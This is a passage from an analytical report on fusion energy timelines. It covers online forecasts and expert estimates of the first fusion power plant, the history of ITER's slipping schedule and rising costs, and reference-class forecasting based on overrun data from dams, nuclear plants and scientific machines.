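People on forecasting websites have less to gain from an early date. On Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities and the site combines them. By July 2025, 251 people had answered Metaculus's 2016 question about when the first 100-megawatt fusion power plant would start operating, and the median forecast was November 2041. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from May 2034 to September 2055, so the forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the wait would last at least another thirty years.

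About seven months earlier, the Metaculus median had been October 2040. The date had slipped 13 months in seven, a slip rate of nearly 2, though only three forecasters had joined since and such a short period is weak evidence of a trend. Forecasters on the site expected profit to take longer still, with a median of October 2046 for the first yearly profit at a private fusion company.

In January 2025, Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a smaller market called *When will nuclear fusion reactor be commercialized?* It gave a 47% chance of commercialisation in the 2030s or earlier, 26% in the 2040s and 23% in the 2050s, which puts the median just after 2040. That is close to the Metaculus date, but the terms were much looser. A reactor on the Moon or in a submarine would count, even if it produced no net energy, as long as using it made economic sense.

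One fusion forecast could not be judged right or wrong because its terms were imprecise. *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) drew forecasts from 138 Metaculus users. Their median was March 2024 when NIF passed a scientific gain of 1 on 5 December 2022. Eleven days later, Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous". If it had accepted the National Academies' definition of ignition, the forecasters would have been about fifteen months too pessimistic.

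The amount people invest in fusion also implies how likely they think it is to succeed. If success would be worth $V$ to the electricity system and investors stake $I$ on it, then in the simplest case they break even when their probability of success is $p = I/V$. *Is Fusion Too Late?* uses a more elaborate version of this calculation, with a model of Europe's energy system, and finds implied probabilities of commercialisation below 20% in most cases. This is probably the most pessimistic estimate of what investors believe, and it may be too low. Much of the benefit of a cheaper grid would go to customers, so investors could be confident in fusion and still spend far less than it would be worth to society.

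### What outside scientists and economists say

Independent assessments tend to give later dates than the companies do. In 2024, the German news site Heise reported on an expert assessment that put the first fusion power plant at least 20 years away, and perhaps 25. That would be too late to contribute much to Germany's climate target for 2045 or Europe's for 2050. Economists at the German research institute DIW Berlin are more pessimistic. Christian von Hirschhausen, one of those economists, says in CIJ Europe's *DIW Berlin* that fusion is "no closer to market use today than it was in the 1950s". That is defensible if market use means sales, but it leaves out the 40,000-fold rise in the tokamak's triple product.

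Most physicists who know fusion well have a stake in it. *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion for energy* (2025) calls the start-ups' dates "outrageous claims" and expects their efforts to collapse and harm the reputation of government programmes. Its author is a lifelong believer in fusion, but is also asking for a new government laboratory to pursue it. Turchi worked for a small fusion company, yet wrote in 2022 that a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away. His pessimism runs against his interest, so it deserves a little more weight.

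Tammy Ma of Livermore told Gizmodo that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five". Her 40-year range is nearly twice as wide as the middle half of the Metaculus forecast. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, thought that some machine would probably produce net energy within ten years, after all equipment losses. The public may be just as hopeful. Takeda told Gizmodo about a poll of 4,000 people in Japan in which "within 10 years" was the most common answer to when fusion would first generate electricity, though only 27% chose it.

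Predicted waits often get shorter as readers pass them on. In *Your Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a plasma physicist reviewed a book on fusion and added some predictions. In the LessWrong discussion *forecasting fusion power*, one reader took the review to mean that commercial fusion was 10 to 15 years away. Another replied that the prediction was for a gain above 5 in research reactors, and that commercial power might follow in 30 years if everything went well.

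### The same milestone from different groups

The first plant to supply electricity is the closest thing to a common milestone across the forecasts. The FIA's 2025 survey answers are grouped into five-year bands. If the answers are spread evenly within each band, the median is close to 2035.

| Group | Date of estimate | Basis | First plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion companies (Fusion Industry Association) | 2025 | 45 companies | About 2035 |
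| Published remarks (Takeda and colleagues) | 2022 | Curve through 23 waits | About 2040 |
| Forecasters (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 251 people | November 2041 |
| German assessment (Heise) | 2024 | Expert review | 2044 at the earliest, perhaps 2049 |

The companies are the most optimistic, by about five to fifteen years. Their need for funding is an obvious explanation, since a start-up that expected its first plant in 2050 would struggle to raise money from investors who want returns within a decade or so. But the companies also know about designs and results they haven't published, and some of the gap comes from how the questions are worded. The 50-megawatt plant that Helion has promised Microsoft would count under the FIA's question but would be too small for Metaculus's.

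The groups aren't independent either. Forecasters read the companies' announcements, and several of the newest remarks in Takeda's table report companies' promises. The groups' agreement on a date around 2040 is therefore weaker evidence than if each had worked from different information.

### Why surveys can't yet show who is right

A repeated survey can show how opinion changes if the question stays the same and the sample doesn't change too much. Since 2021 the companies' most common answer has remained the 2030s, so their date hasn't visibly slipped. But a company that moved its target from 2031 to 2039 would still answer "the 2030s", so answers given by decade can hide years of delay.

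Nobody can judge a forecast's accuracy before its date arrives, and Japan is one of the few countries with expert surveys old enough to check. Its government has asked specialists about future technologies roughly every five years since the early 1970s. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer a questionnaire more than once and see the group's earlier answers in between. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* describes how later experts assessed whether the technologies in the first five surveys had arrived.

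The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how many of the forecast topics had been realised about twenty years after each survey. Assessors judged that 28% of the topics in the first survey had been fully realised, but only 10% of those in the fifth. Including partly realised topics raises the shares to 64% and 68%, which puts the fifth survey slightly ahead. The forecasts cover up to thirty years, so some of the unrealised topics weren't yet due.

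The earliest of the current fusion forecasts can soon be checked. Of the 41 companies that told the FIA in 2025 when they would supply the grid, three said before 2030.

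## ITER: how the schedule and the budget grew

ITER's managers have published dates for the same machine since 2006, so anyone can check their forecasts against events. The tokamak's main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. The machine will not generate electricity. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) specifies pulses of 400 seconds, long enough for the temperatures of the plasma and the structure around it to settle. A later goal is a gain of at least 5 in steady operation.

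### Seven members and one machine

The project goes back to a 1985 summit in Geneva, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to develop fusion energy "for the benefit of all mankind". Design work began two years later, with Europe and Japan as partners. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the United States withdrew in 1998 because of the €10 billion price. By 2001 the remaining partners had a revised design at half the cost. The United States came back in 2003, and China and South Korea joined. After an 18-month deadlock over the site, the partners chose Cadarache, in southern France, in 2005. In 2006 India joined, and the seven members set up the ITER Organization by treaty.

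Europe bears 5/11 of the construction cost and each of the other six members bears 1/11. France, as the host country, pays a fifth of Europe's part, so its share equals that of the United States or China. According to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), the members supply about 90% of the machine in kind, as finished parts rather than money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts from industry, and Europe's is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. The ITER Organization has to assemble the parts, but it isn't the customer of most of the companies that make them.

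This arrangement also makes the members dependent on one another. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia remains a member and supplier despite European sanctions. Russia built one of the large ring-shaped magnets and is making parts for the divertor and the heating system.

### Ten years away in 2006 and in 2024

The table gives the main schedules since the treaty. "Full magnetic energy" means running the magnets and the plasma current at their full design values.

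| Year of schedule | First operation | Years away | Full magnetic energy | D-T operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First plasma, 2016 | 10 | – | – |
| 2011 | First plasma, 2019 | 8 | – | – |
| 2012 | First plasma, 2020 | 8 | – | – |
| 2016 | First plasma, 2025 | 9 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Research operations, 2034 | 10 | 2036 | 2039 |

Physics World gives the dates up to 2012, and ITER gives the later ones. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) gives the original target for first plasma as 2018, but Physics World and Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026) both give 2016.

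The European Court of Auditors points out that the ITER Council, on which all the members sit, endorsed the 2024 baseline schedule as a working plan but did not formally approve it. In October 2025 Barabaschi, ITER's director-general since 2022, wrote that the Council had signalled its overall approval of the schedule and had approved spending up to the end of 2028, provided the members' governments agreed.

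First operation was ten years away in 2006 and ten years away again in 2024. The slip rate was therefore 1 for first operation and 0.5 for D-T operation:

$$s_{\text{first}} = \frac{2034-2016}{2024-2006} = 1 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{D-T}} = \frac{2039-2035}{2024-2016} = 0.5$$

Although these rates cover different periods, the gap between them remains when the periods match. From 2016 to 2024, the planned date for first operation slipped by nine years, or about 1.1 years per year, more than twice the rate for D-T operation.

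Small differences in the slip rate have large effects on when something happens. If a schedule slips by $s$ years per year, a wait of $W$ years shrinks by only $1-s$ years each year, so the event happens after $W/(1-s)$ years. In 2024, D-T operation was planned for 2039, 15 years away. At a slip rate of 0.5 it would take 30 years and start in 2054, and at a rate of 1 it would never start. A rate based on two schedules is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

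D-T experiments should begin in 2039, the year under which Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's projected triple product, but Barabaschi gives 2044 for a gain of 10, two years after the treaty expires. The members can extend the treaty by ten years, to 2052, but the new plan runs until 2059. The auditors also note that a French decree requires the reactor to be in operation by April 2037 unless France grants more time. They put the start of research operations in 2035, a year later than ITER does, which would be about two years before the deadline.

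### Why the 2034 machine will be more complete

The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test in hydrogen at a current of 100,000 amperes, less than 1% of the 15 million that ITER needs for its main goal. Neither the divertor nor the shield blocks that protect the vacuum vessel would have been ready. Staff would then have returned to assembly, alternating it with experiments in four stages, and reached full current in about 2033.

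The machine planned for 2034 will have its divertor, its shield blocks, 50 megawatts of heating and the coils that control the plasma from inside the vessel. Its temporary inner wall won't be water-cooled, so the wall can't leak water into the vessel if a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma, damages it. ITER plans 27 months of experiments with hydrogen and deuterium, building up to full current and full magnetic field in 2036. Workers will then install the remaining parts for deuterium-tritium operation.

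Even then, neutron exposure will increase in two phases. *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024) explains that the first D-T phase aims for a gain of 10 but only about 1% of the total neutron exposure in ITER's specification. Measurements from that phase should help persuade the regulator that the second phase, at full exposure, will be safe.

Barabaschi told reporters in 2024 that the abandoned first plasma had been "rather symbolic". That is fair scientifically, so full magnetic energy, which slipped by three years, is a better measure of the delay than first operation. But first plasma would also have tested the hardware early, and ITER now has to wait nine more years for that test. To reduce the risk, it has built an on-site facility to cool and test some of the magnets before installing them.

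The slip rate can be adjusted for the change of definition. By 2016, the planned date for first plasma had slipped nine years, from 2016 to 2025. Adding only the three or four years that the later milestones have slipped since then gives 12 or 13 years of delay over 18 years, or about 0.7 years of delay per year. By that measure, ITER has been getting closer by only about four months a year.

### What ITER costs

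Cost estimates for ITER are harder to compare than its dates, because they cover different things and use the prices of different years:

| Date of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About €10 billion | The design before its revision |
| 2001 | About €5 billion | The revised design |
| 2010 | About €15 billion | The detailed design |
| 2016 | About €20 billion | Construction |
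| July 2024 | A further €5 billion | The new schedule |
| End of 2024 | €25.8 billion | Europe's obligations alone, in 2024 prices |

The 2016 figure comes from Feore, who gives the original estimate as €5.9 billion. The last figure comes from the European Court of Auditors, and the others are from Physics World.

Inflation and higher material prices explain only a small part of the growth. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly 60% between 2001 and 2024, enough to raise €5 billion to about €8 billion. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also pushed up the price of materials. Fusion for Energy estimates in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) that this added €224 million to Europe's costs in 2008 prices, or a little over €300 million in 2024 prices.

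Exchange rates also affect the total in euros, because six of the seven members mostly pay their manufacturers in other currencies. The total can therefore rise or fall even if the members spend the same amount at home.

Changes in scope have both raised and lowered the cost. The 2024 plan adds a temporary wall, magnet tests and 48 more gyrotrons, which generate microwaves to heat the plasma, but it postpones some complex tools and starts with a smaller building for handling contaminated parts.

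In-kind accounting causes the most confusion. The members agreed in advance on a value for each part, and ITER credits a member with that value when the part passes its checks. Fusion for Energy explains that the credit doesn't depend on what the part cost. A member that spends €200 million on a part valued at €100 million still receives €100 million of credit. A total of the agreed values would leave out the other €100 million.

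Published totals for ITER can therefore be lower than what a single member spends on its share. In November 2026, Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, citing NucNet, put the cost of the whole project at €22 billion. Europe alone expects to spend €25.8 billion on its share, which is less than half of the project. At the 2024 press conference, Barabaschi declined to give a total because of the "complexity" of the in-kind contributions.

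### Europe's bill and a disputed American estimate

The European figure is the most useful because it appears in audited accounts and uses a stated price level. At the end of 2023, Fusion for Energy expected to spend €21.2 billion on its obligations to ITER, or €21.6 billion in 2024 prices. A year later it expected to spend €25.8 billion, a real increase of €4.2 billion. The auditors attribute most of the increase to the 2024 schedule.

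This increase in Europe's estimate is hard to reconcile with the €5 billion that Barabaschi announced for the whole project. Europe's 5/11 share of €5 billion would be about €2.3 billion, but its estimate rose by nearly twice that. Either the two figures cover different costs, or the 2024 schedule will cost the members considerably more than €5 billion in total.

In 2018 the auditors found that Europe's construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, since 2010 (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns*, 2018). This implies a starting figure of a little over €6 billion, which fits Europe's share of the €15 billion total. Comparing these older figures with the €25.8 billion requires checking the price level first, because Fusion for Energy still gives some of its costs in 2008 prices.

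A much larger total, $65 billion, has circulated since 2018, and people usually attribute it to the US Department of Energy. ITER's management disputed it and stood by a figure about a third as large. Accounts of the estimate seldom show how the department reached it, so it should count as unconfirmed. But it is easy to see how a total of that size could arise. Dividing Europe's expected spending by its share of the project gives

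$$\frac{€25.8\ \text{billion}}{5/11} \approx €57\ \text{billion}$$

This calculation assumes that every member pays as much as Europe does for parts with the same agreed value. Wages and prices are lower in India and China, so €57 billion is probably too high. Nobody can calculate a reliable total unless all seven members publish what they have spent.

### How the early delays arose

The members signed the ITER treaty in 2006, but according to Physics World, ITER completed the detailed design only in 2010. That year the cost estimate reached €15 billion, three times the 2001 figure, although consumer prices had risen by only about a fifth. In 2011 the target date for first plasma moved from 2016 to 2019. The timing suggests that the original budget and schedule were based on an incomplete design.

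Dividing the manufacturing among the members made the work harder to coordinate. For the divertor, for example, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe makes the inner targets and the supporting bodies, and Russia makes the domes between them. A Chinese-led consortium then assembles each unit and sends it to France. The members also divided the work on the vacuum vessel, a steel ring made of nine sectors that weigh 440 tonnes each. South Korea was originally to make two sectors and Europe seven, but Europe transferred two to South Korea in 2016. South Korea delivered its four between 2020 and November 2024, and Europe's last sector reached the site around the start of October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began.

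Shared manufacturing also had benefits. The largest magnets need a superconductor called niobium-tin. World production had been about 15 tonnes a year, but nine suppliers in six of ITER's members raised it to as much as 100 tonnes a year and delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. One country's industry probably could not have done this as quickly, and probably would not have wanted to build factories for a single customer. Even so, making the magnets, including the superconductor, took about 17 years.

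An independent review in 2014 found ITER in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul of its management. In April 2016 the European Parliament's budgetary control committee voted unanimously against signing off the ITER budget because of cost overruns, delays and mismanagement (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016). ITER's members agreed on a new schedule the same year, with first plasma in 2025.

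### Why the 2016 schedule failed

The pandemic doesn't explain a delay of nine years, although it closed factories, held up shipping and made parts hard to inspect. ITER acknowledged in October 2020, about seven months into the pandemic, that it could no longer achieve first plasma in 2025, so the schedule must have had little slack. Barabaschi later called the planning "too optimistic" and said managers could have foreseen some of the difficulties, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024).

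Then inspectors found defects in parts that had already reached the site. Some vessel sectors had misshapen edges where welders would have to join them together. Workers had to add metal to these edges and machine them to the required tolerances. They had repaired four sectors by mid-2025.

The second defect was in the thermal shield, a set of cooled panels that keeps heat away from the magnets, which have to stay at about 4 kelvin. Inspectors found three leaks. Engineers traced them to stress corrosion cracking, in which chemical attack and mechanical strain together crack a metal. The chemical attack came from chloride left on the surface near the welds. The cracks had spread too far to cut out, so ITER replaced all the cooling pipes with ones made of a more corrosion-resistant steel. It also had to strip and polish the panels.

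France's nuclear regulator paused assembly in early 2022 because of concerns about radiation shielding. Assembly of the machine's core resumed in September 2024, after ITER repaired enough of the parts. By then, ITER had used eight of the nine years that the 2016 schedule allowed for reaching first plasma.

These causes made one another worse, so nobody can say exactly how many years each one added. Repairing a vessel sector also delays the shield and magnets that go around it, and the regulator's questions are harder to answer while the parts don't match their drawings.

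### From beryllium to tungsten

ITER's designers chose beryllium, a light metal, for the inner wall, but replaced it with tungsten in the 2024 plan. Beryllium is toxic, wears away under the plasma and holds on to tritium. Research had also shown that beryllium armour could form bridges during a disruption, exposing parts of the wall to destructive electromagnetic forces. Tungsten has a much higher melting point, and designers of future power plants already expect to use it.

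Tungsten creates a different difficulty because its atoms radiate strongly when they get into the plasma, and ITER's plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium. The project therefore needs more heating power. The number of gyrotrons for D-T operation has risen from 24 to 72, and Europe has offered to build up to 16 of the extra ones in return for a smaller cash contribution. ITER has also added a system that coats the wall with boron to keep impurities down. Barabaschi reports that nothing in experiments or computer models rules out a gain of 10.

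ITER switched from beryllium to tungsten after manufacturers had finished several full-size prototypes of the beryllium panels and more than half of the shield blocks behind them, so engineers are altering the thickness of the new panels to fit the existing blocks. Designing, testing and manufacturing the tungsten wall are all happening at once, which Barabaschi calls "a delicate balance". The switch has probably added more to the cost than to the delay, because the repairs were already holding up assembly and ITER won't need the final water-cooled wall until it runs on deuterium-tritium fuel.

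### Performance since 2023

ITER reorganised its staff and assembly contracts in 2023 and has since kept to its plan. Managers track this by dividing the value of the work completed by the value of the work planned for the same period (the schedule performance index) and by what the completed work cost (the cost performance index). In *ITER*, a January 2026 presentation in Tokyo, Barabaschi reported 1.03 for schedule and 1.15 for cost over the previous two years. ITER had therefore done 3% more work than planned and paid about 13% less for it than budgeted.

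Both indices measure progress against the 2024 plan, so they exclude the delays before it. Any project can bring its indices back to 1 by adopting a slower schedule. They do show that the new plan was realistic for its first two years, unlike the earlier ones. Europe's record is slightly weaker. Fusion for Energy completed 91% of the milestones due in 2025, its best annual result.

Assembly of the tokamak has sped up. Workers make each module by fitting a thermal shield and two magnets around a vessel sector, then lower it into the pit where the tokamak will stand. One module took 18 months to assemble and install in 2021, but the two installed in spring 2025 took 7.5 and 6.5 months. ITER had installed six of the nine modules by July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

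The crew installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November. Voltgrid News reports that it was the first to be fitted between two modules already in place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. ITER now expects to install the last two by early spring 2027, while NucNet gives the second quarter. Since April 2025 the modules have gone in about three months apart on average. At that pace the ninth would follow in June, so the crew would have to work faster to finish by early spring.

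Other large parts are in place or on site. In June 2026, workers positioned the sixth and last module of the central solenoid, the magnet that drives the current in the plasma, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Europe's final vessel sector was the last large component to arrive.

Most of the precision work is still to come. ITER plans to weld all nine sectors together at the same time, but the regulator must first accept two sets of safety documents, one of which ITER was due to submit in 2026. Workers then have to fit 440 shield blocks, 54 divertor units and 18 kilometres of cable inside the vessel. ITER plans to close the cryostat, the vacuum chamber around the whole machine, by 2033. About 18 months of tests follow, including six months in reserve. The modules' six-month lead is small compared with the roughly seven years left before research begins.

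### A shortage of cash

The indices also don't show whether the members will keep paying. Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from three unions of European Commission staff, reports that the ITER Council agreed the organisation should plan for about €170 million less each year, a fifth of its annual income, because several members were expected to contribute less cash. Management decided to cut 6–8% of posts, which would be about 65 to 87 people based on the March 2026 staff of 1,091.

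ITER would also postpone work on about twenty systems to save some €200 million by the end of 2028. According to a management message cited in the letter, most of this work can wait without delaying research operations, and ITER might catch up before 2029. Postponing it still uses up spare time in the schedule that the project may need later.

The unions aren't neutral, since they oppose the job cuts, but they quote management's messages in detail. ITER (2026) praised the project's progress in its public statement after the Council's June meeting and mentioned no shortfall. The Council had noted in its November 2025 statement that ITER was spending less than planned.

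The European Court of Auditors had already warned that Europe and France might not be able to sustain their higher contributions. Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021–27 has fallen by €1,052 million, or 19%. A cost index above 1 means ITER needs less money, but efficiency savings cannot make up for a cut of that size for long.

### Fusion physics or a first-of-a-kind project

ITER's delays have come from problems familiar to builders of large bridges or particle accelerators: an unfinished design, misshapen steel, corroded pipes, optimistic planning and disputes over who should make what. Unexpected plasma behaviour in the machine hasn't contributed, because ITER hasn't yet produced a plasma. At the National Ignition Facility, by contrast, the laser was finished but the fuel wouldn't ignite.

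Physics explains much of ITER's size, and that size makes every mistake expensive. The machine is nearly ten times as large as any existing tokamak by volume and weight. Its main magnets will store 41 gigajoules of energy, compared with about one gigajoule in the previous record holder, at the CERN particle physics laboratory. In his Tokyo presentation, Barabaschi traced ITER's radius of about six metres to three requirements. On cautious assumptions, the triple product requires a current of 15 million amperes. The pulses have to last long enough for the structure to reach a steady temperature. The designers also left more than 1.2 metres between the plasma and the magnets for shielding and, potentially, for breeding tritium.

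Barabaschi argues that stronger magnets, the usual proposal for making a tokamak smaller, would have made little difference to ITER. Between 1999 and 2001, its designers studied a version with a stronger field and found that it would be only slightly smaller, cost more and put more heat on each part of the wall. The superconductor takes up only 4% of the cross-section on the inner side of the ring, so a better one would free little space. Barabaschi has an interest in defending the design, and several private companies are betting that he is wrong, at least for machines with different goals.

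But Barabaschi attributes the cost mainly to "organizational complexity and political compromises", followed by technical complexity, growing requirements and the problems of building anything for the first time. He doesn't blame physics, and he says that ITER could have been faster and cheaper. He recommends avoiding awkward splits in deliveries, involving manufacturers during the design, demanding high precision only where it matters, and leaving enough room for people to assemble the parts.

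A single company or country could follow most of that advice, so ITER's slip rate is probably too pessimistic for projects with simpler management. The rate still has some relevance to them, because any group that builds a large D-T tokamak will need a vacuum vessel with precise welds, cooled walls, powerful magnets and a licence. ITER also shares its software and staff expertise with private companies, so some of its lessons will help them.

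Physics problems could cause further delays after 2034. ITER will have to keep tungsten out of the plasma and stop disruptions from producing beams of fast electrons that can burn through the wall. To limit the damage, it plans to fire frozen pellets of hydrogen and neon into a failing plasma from 27 injectors. In tests on smaller tokamaks, the pellet fragments didn't penetrate far enough under some conditions, and researchers are still working out whether mixing the two gases will solve this at ITER's scale. The schedule allows five years from the first D-T experiments to a gain of 10, which no tokamak has come close to reaching.

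## How other energy forecasts and large projects turned out

ITER's delays had particular causes, such as corroded pipes and misshapen steel, but most large construction projects run late and over budget. Forecasters can allow for this by comparing a planned project with a reference class, which is a set of similar completed projects. A fusion plant partly resembles the projects in several classes, and their records differ enormously.

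### Overruns by type of project

Probably the largest collection of project data belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, and his colleagues at Oxford. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the final decision to build, after removing inflation. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, give average delays from an earlier version of the data, as a share of the planned construction time:

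| Type of project | Projects in the cost data | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% | 22% |
| Fossil-fuelled power | 136 | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% | 42% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 65% |

Cost overruns for dams and nuclear plants vary widely around their averages, because a project's cost can't fall far below its estimate but can rise to many times the estimate. In the 2019 data, the median overrun for the 269 dams was 32% and the mean was 96%. Without one project, at Visegrad, which overran by 5,142%, the mean would be about 77%. *Big is Fragile* (2016) found that costs more than doubled for two in ten of 245 large dams and more than tripled for one in ten.

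Flyvbjerg and his colleagues fitted a curve to the worst overruns in their data. In this model, the chance that a project costs more than $x$ times its estimate falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large. For all types except solar, wind, pipelines and transmission lines, they put $\alpha$ at 0.97. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, extreme overruns are so common that the average never settles, no matter how many projects are added. Real budgets are finite, so the model can't hold for arbitrarily large overruns, but it is a good reason to look at the whole spread of overruns and not just the mean.

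Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher now at Boston University, has collected separate data on energy projects. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 401 electricity projects in 57 countries, and a follow-up article by the same three researchers gives the mean cost overrun as 66.3%. By 2025 Sovacool and Hanee Ryu had data on 662 energy projects, which on average cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer, as Laura Hurley reports for the university. Nuclear plants overran by 102.5%, fairly close to Flyvbjerg's figure.

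Nuclear plants can dominate the average overrun for clean energy projects. Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, found a mean overrun of 84% across 482 projects, but only 17% when they excluded nuclear power. They also point out that their data include only financed, completed projects, and so leave out plants that investors abandoned during construction.

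Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame the overruns on optimism and, where projects compete for money, deliberate underestimates. They argue that bad luck can't explain the pattern, because luck should produce about as many underruns as overruns, but 77% of dams went over budget, and their record has not improved in sixty years. Selection probably contributes too. Even if every estimate were honest, some would be too low by chance, and those projects would look cheaper and win approval more often. These causes could also apply to fusion, since governments and investors choose between rival designs partly on promised costs and dates.

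### ITER and other scientific machines

In 2006 ITER's managers expected to begin operation in ten years, and they now expect it to take 28, a delay of 180%. Comparable milestones have moved by only 12 or 13 years, a delay of about 125%, which is nearly twice the average for nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg and Budzier treat a delay of 127% or more as an outlier among dams, and only 6% of dams are delayed that much. Europe alone now expects to spend about three times the 2001 estimate for the whole machine, after adjusting for inflation. The two figures don't cover exactly the same work, but ITER's cost overrun is clearly larger than the average for any type of power plant in the table.

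Not every big scientific machine turns out this way. The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, which makes beams of neutrons for studying materials, was finished in 2006, close to its approved schedule and its budget of $1.4 billion. Six national laboratories supplied the parts, so sharing out the work needn't ruin a project, though in this case a single government department paid all six. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, did much worse than ITER. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the estimated total had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion. NASA did finish the James Webb Space Telescope, but it went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

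The Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State, which exposed reactor fuel to fast neutrons, may be a closer precedent for fusion. In 1967 American officials expected it to cost $87.5 million and start in early 1974, according to GAO's *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*. By 1975 they expected it to cost $512 million and start in 1980, which it did. Part of the sixfold increase was inflation, but little of it was due to new physics, because a fast-neutron reactor had already produced electricity in 1951.

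### Reference-class forecasting, with an example

People usually estimate a project's cost by adding up the parts of their own plan. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the "inside view" and recommended starting from an "outside view", the results of similar projects. *The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, dates the first practical use of the resulting method, reference-class forecasting, to a Scottish public transport project in 2004.

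A forecaster first collects at least 20 or 30 finished projects of a similar kind, with every overrun measured from the same stage of planning. The next step is to sort the overruns by size and work out how often each size occurred. The people paying for the project then decide how much risk they will accept, and the forecaster raises the estimate to match. If $C_0$ is the original estimate and a share $p$ of past projects overran by $u_p$ or less, the new budget is

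$$C_p = C_0\,(1 + u_p)$$

The project then has a probability $p$ of staying within budget, provided it is no riskier than the earlier ones. A forecaster who thinks it is safer can lower the budget figure, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier want hard evidence for any such adjustment, because otherwise it brings the optimism back.

Suppose a company decides at the start of 2028 to build the first fusion power station of its kind, expecting it to cost $5 billion and promising to open it in eight years. Its likely overruns could be forecast from those of a class of past projects. Dams are one possible class, because they are large, custom-built and tied to a site. Half of them had cost overruns of 34% or less, and 80% had overruns of 104% or less. For another possible class, made up of 194 nuclear power plants and 22 waste stores, the corresponding figures are 67% and 202%. The median delay is 27% for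 dams and 40% for pressurised-water reactors, according to Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that makes such forecasts.

| Basis | Budget with a 50% chance of being enough | Budget with an 80% chance of being enough | Opening date with the median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's plan | $5 billion | $5 billion | Start of 2036 |
| Dams | $6.7 billion | $10.2 billion | Early 2038 |
| Nuclear projects | $8.4 billion | $15.1 billion | Early 2039 |

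The choice of class changes the budget by about $1.7 billion and the opening date by a year for a company willing to accept even odds. The budget difference rises to $4.9 billion, almost the plant's original cost, for a lender who wants 80% certainty. Construction and financing make up most of the cost of a first fusion plant's electricity, so a threefold overrun would nearly triple the price of its power.

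The forecast depends on which kind of project the company compares its plant with. If it chose solar farms, it could expect to pay about $5 billion and open on time. If it chose only heavy-water reactors, their median delay of 142% would move the opening to 2047, although that figure rests on just 11 reactors. Adding more projects of the same kind makes much less difference. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), which used an earlier set of dams, recommended adding 99% for an 80% chance of staying within budget, compared with 104% in the larger set.

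Both forecasts in the table are probably too low for most fusion plants that companies have announced. They use overruns measured from the final decision to build, when engineers have usually done much of the design. Fusion companies often announce costs and dates years before that decision. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say the most common mistake in reference-class forecasting is applying overruns from a late stage to an early estimate.

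### Fission and breeders fell short

Forecasts of how many fission plants the world will build have a poor record. In 1975 the IAEA called nuclear power a "disturbing exception" among forecasts that had otherwise matched experience well. In 1980 it expected the world to have 1,030 to 1,650 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. At the end of 2024 the world had 377 gigawatts, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025). The agency's high forecast for 2050 is now 992 gigawatts, which is lower than its 1980 low forecast for 2000.

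The IAEA gradually lowered its forecasts, but even its low estimates were too optimistic. A chart from the IAEA (1989) plots the low estimates from 1980, 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1987, and each line runs below the one before.

Part of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. In 1973 French planners expected their country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430, according to figures from Global Chance. Their forecast for 1975, just two years ahead, was only 8% too high. American models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated energy use in 2000. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes this to the oil price shocks of the late 1970s and the efficiency measures that followed, which the modellers had not foreseen. A fusion forecast could fail in the same way if the machine works but too few customers need it.

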